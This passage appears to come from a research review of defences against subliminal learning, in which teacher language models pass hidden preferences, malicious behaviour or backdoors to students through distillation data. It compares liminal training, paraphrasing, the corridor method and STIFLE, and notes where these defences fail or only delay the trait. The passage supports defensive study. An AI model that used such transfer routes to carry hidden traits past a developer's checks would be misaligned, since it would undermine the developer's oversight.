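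They tested the method on five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teachers prompted to love a particular animal wrote either number lists or reasoning traces for GSM8K maths problems. They discarded traces with wrong answers. They then measured the probability that a student would begin its reply to a question about animals with the animal its teacher was prompted to love. The table gives the average change in this probability from the base model, in percentage points.

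| | Neutral teacher | Trait teacher, ordinary training | Trait teacher, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait, number lists | +0.03 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Trait, reasoning traces | −0.17 | +3.32 | +0.85 |
| GSM8K accuracy, reasoning traces | +25.2 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

On reasoning traces, liminal training kept about 29% of the trait and 97% of the maths gain, so on average it clearly reduced the trait much more than the maths gain. The 29% is approximate because the control students trained without the penalty.

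Results varied widely around the averages. In Gemma, a wolf preference rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary training and still reached 23% with liminal training. In Llama, the average trait gain was only 0.86 points with ordinary training, and liminal training reduced it to 0.32. But Llama's maths gain fell from 34.8 points to 27.5. This 7.3-point loss was the largest of any model, even though Llama had little trait transfer to prevent on these traces.

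It is also unclear when the researchers measured the trait, because they describe their figures in one place as averages over training and in another as values at the end. If the figures are averages, a defence that only delayed the trait would score well too.

The timing of the penalty matters. In another experiment, a GPT-4.1 nano teacher solved the maths problems in French, and a small Qwen student trained on its solutions. The French is visible in the data, so this isn't hidden trait transfer, but the experiment shows how different penalty schedules trade off keeping the student from picking up French against letting it learn the maths.

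| Schedule of the penalty | Replies to English questions in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only during the first pass kept 3% of the French habit and 91% of the maths gain. Applying it only during the last pass kept 49% of the habit and 43% of the gain, no better than a general slowdown. However, the French figures are averages over training, which makes a late penalty look worse because they include the passes before it starts.

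Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why an early penalty works best. They also couldn't reliably transfer misalignment in these models, so they have no evidence that liminal training would stop it from transferring.

### Paraphrasing and frozen layers

The same researchers compared liminal training with two simpler defences on the reasoning traces. One was to freeze some of the student's layers, because Schrodi and colleagues had found that early layers are important for transfer. Freezing only partly reduced the trait, and freezing more layers made the student learn less maths.

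The other was paraphrasing, and the trait still transferred in many cases. But Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased only the instructions in the prompts, so the student still trained on the teacher's exact answers. This is a much weaker defence than rewriting the answers.

Who writes a paraphrase also matters. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, asked animal-loving GPT-4.1 nano teachers to reword sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a language-model judge rated faithful. After training on 10,000 of these paraphrases, students named dolphins 19.1 points more often than control students did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. For elephants and wolves the differences were under 3 points, and for owls the difference could have been due to chance.

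The preference transferred even when the sentences contradicted it. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, and its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control did. Blank and colleagues replicated transfer through paraphrases with a tiger preference in Llama, and found that a single steering vector carried the preference there too.

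These experiments used the trait teacher as the paraphraser, so they don't test rewriting by a clean model. They suggest that a developer who rewrites a dataset should avoid the teacher, or any model that might share its trait. Otherwise, the new wording could carry the trait as effectively as the old wording did.

### When the penalty only delays the trait

Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training on the digit classifier. The student's accuracy on real digits fell from 55.28% to 48.97%. Since guessing gives about 10%, the student kept roughly 86% of the transfer.

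The penalty weakened the student's push towards the trait during the first pass, but the smaller pushes still accumulated in the same direction. As the penalty faded, the student's digit recognition improved faster and largely caught up. Kitkana and Arora suggest that such a delay may explain why the method appears effective elsewhere.

This outcome is plausible because the penalty is zero by the end of liminal training, so the student is minimising the ordinary loss again. Any lasting protection must come from the path that training took, or from training ending before the student fully acquired the trait. Nobody appears to have tested whether the animal preferences return when the language-model students are trained for much longer after the penalty fades.

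Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, gives another reason for caution. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues suppressed such misalignment with a KL penalty, but that it returned after a little training without the penalty. In their own tests, a KL penalty prevented the misalignment but made the model do poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the base model's. The penalty discourages useful departures from the base model as well as harmful ones.

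Removing the trait's part of each update worked much better in the digit classifier, as described earlier. When the student's gradient g pointed partly along the trait's gradient u, Kitkana and Arora replaced it with

g′ = g − ((g · u) / ‖u‖²) u

This had little effect on distillation because, to a first approximation, the remaining update still makes a fraction sin²φ of the normal progress on the task, where φ is the angle between g and u. At the average cosine similarity of 0.0075, that fraction is 1 − 0.0075², or about 99.994%.

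A defence that blocks one direction and leaves the rest alone can therefore have almost no side effects. But Kitkana and Arora found u by using labelled digits to measure the ability they wanted to block.

### Holding one known direction still

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* applies a similar idea to language models. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't. They then measure how likely the base model finds every answer under trait prompts and under neutral prompts. The differences give a vector w, which they use to track the student:

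c = w · (ℓ_student − ℓ_base)

Each ℓ lists the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the fixed answers under its default prompt. If c rises, the student is moving towards the trait. The training loss then gains the term

λ [ max(0, c − h)² + max(0, −h − c)² ]

While c stays between −h and h, the term is zero and training proceeds as normal. The researchers call this range a corridor and set its width according to the ordinary variation between questions in the base model.

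The corridor cut malicious answers in Qwen from 29.55% to 6.45% without lowering accuracy on the number lists. The general KL penalty in the first table got below 6.45% only at its strongest setting, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The exact rate is uncertain, because it varied by about 5 points between the three training runs and each run's test had only 160 answers.

The corridor also reduced an owl preference in Qwen from 30.7% to 1.7%, and a whale preference from 48.1% to 0.3%. In Llama, the owl preference fell from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the lists dropped by 4.3 points. Accuracy also dropped by 3.5 to 4.2 points for the four other animals, although ordinary training had barely transferred those preferences. A developer who guards against many suspected traits may therefore lose accuracy guarding against some that would barely have transferred anyway.

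The direction may matter less than this account suggests. Constraining a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction left owl answers at 13.0%, compared with 15.4% without a defence. But building w from the same animal questions with shuffled labels reduced owl answers to 2.6%, almost as low as the 2.0% from the correct labels. Holding the student's answers to animal questions steady may be enough to produce this reduction. If so, the student might pass a test made of similar questions and still show the trait elsewhere.

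The method can cover more than one trait at once. When the teacher had a preference for owls and also behaved maliciously, a joint corridor cut owl answers from 21.3% to 1.7% and malicious ones from 43.1% to zero. But the developer has to know each trait well enough to write the questions, and the researchers list unknown traits as an unsolved problem.

### Finding a direction nobody has named

Egan and colleagues remove this requirement with a method called STIFLE. A developer asks one teacher for datasets on several different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. If Δ_j is the weight change from dataset j, the m datasets have the mean and scatter

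Δ̄ = (1/m) Σ_j Δ_j

S = (1/m) Σ_j (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ

and the estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ favours directions in which the datasets agree. Suppose the changes have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 along the trait, and a mean of 5 and a variance of 9 along an unrelated skill that some tasks exercise much more than others. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each mean by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

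The proof that this works rests on three assumptions:

1. The trait pushes every weight change in the same direction, with much less variation relative to its mean than any shared skill.
2. Datasets that exercise a skill more strongly don't also carry the trait more strongly.
3. The parts peculiar to single tasks differ enough to cancel when averaged, and don't vary together with the shared parts.

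A trait that appears only on some tasks, such as a backdoor, would break the first assumption. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is less dangerous because the student won't reliably inherit it, but a backdoor can do serious harm precisely because it appears rarely.

To suppress the trait in a student with weight change Δ, the developer subtracts part of it:

Δ′ = Δ − α (Δ · û) û

At α = 1, this removes the whole component along û. The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including lists of names and minerals, code, maths reasoning and news summaries. Hidden preferences sometimes passed easily through realistic text. When a teacher with a whale preference wrote the news summaries, students trained on them named whales almost every time, although a giraffe preference didn't transfer at all.

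For each test, they estimated û from nine tasks and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. They report that in every task some α between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance. Performance on the list tasks meant only following the format, while on reasoning and summaries it was closer to a useful skill, and code had no suitable measure.

The best α varied, so a developer has to find it by testing for the trait, which must first be identified. Egan and colleagues identify it by raising α well above 1. At values between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when asked about unrelated subjects, which revealed the trait without a test designed for it. It isn't obvious why this works, because at α = 5 the component is four times its original size but points the opposite way.

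STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. If a teacher gave all its datasets the same useful habit, such as clear formatting, the method might pick out that habit instead. Egan and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the result before removing anything. The developer also has to do one training run per dataset.

### What consistency means for random noise

The consistency across examples that exposes a trait to STIFLE also helps the trait survive random noise, because noise obscures individual examples but not what they share. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have combined STIFLE with added noise.

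Noise might hide a trait from STIFLE without stopping its transfer. Suppose training noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each of an adapter's 20 million directions. In the earlier example, a student's push along the trait would still be about 1, give or take 0.2. But the total error would have a length of about 890, and averaging nine datasets would reduce it only to about 300. The average change would be almost entirely noise, and nine datasets are far too few to estimate how the noise varies in so many directions. A developer who adds noise during training may therefore need to run STIFLE on separate students trained without it.
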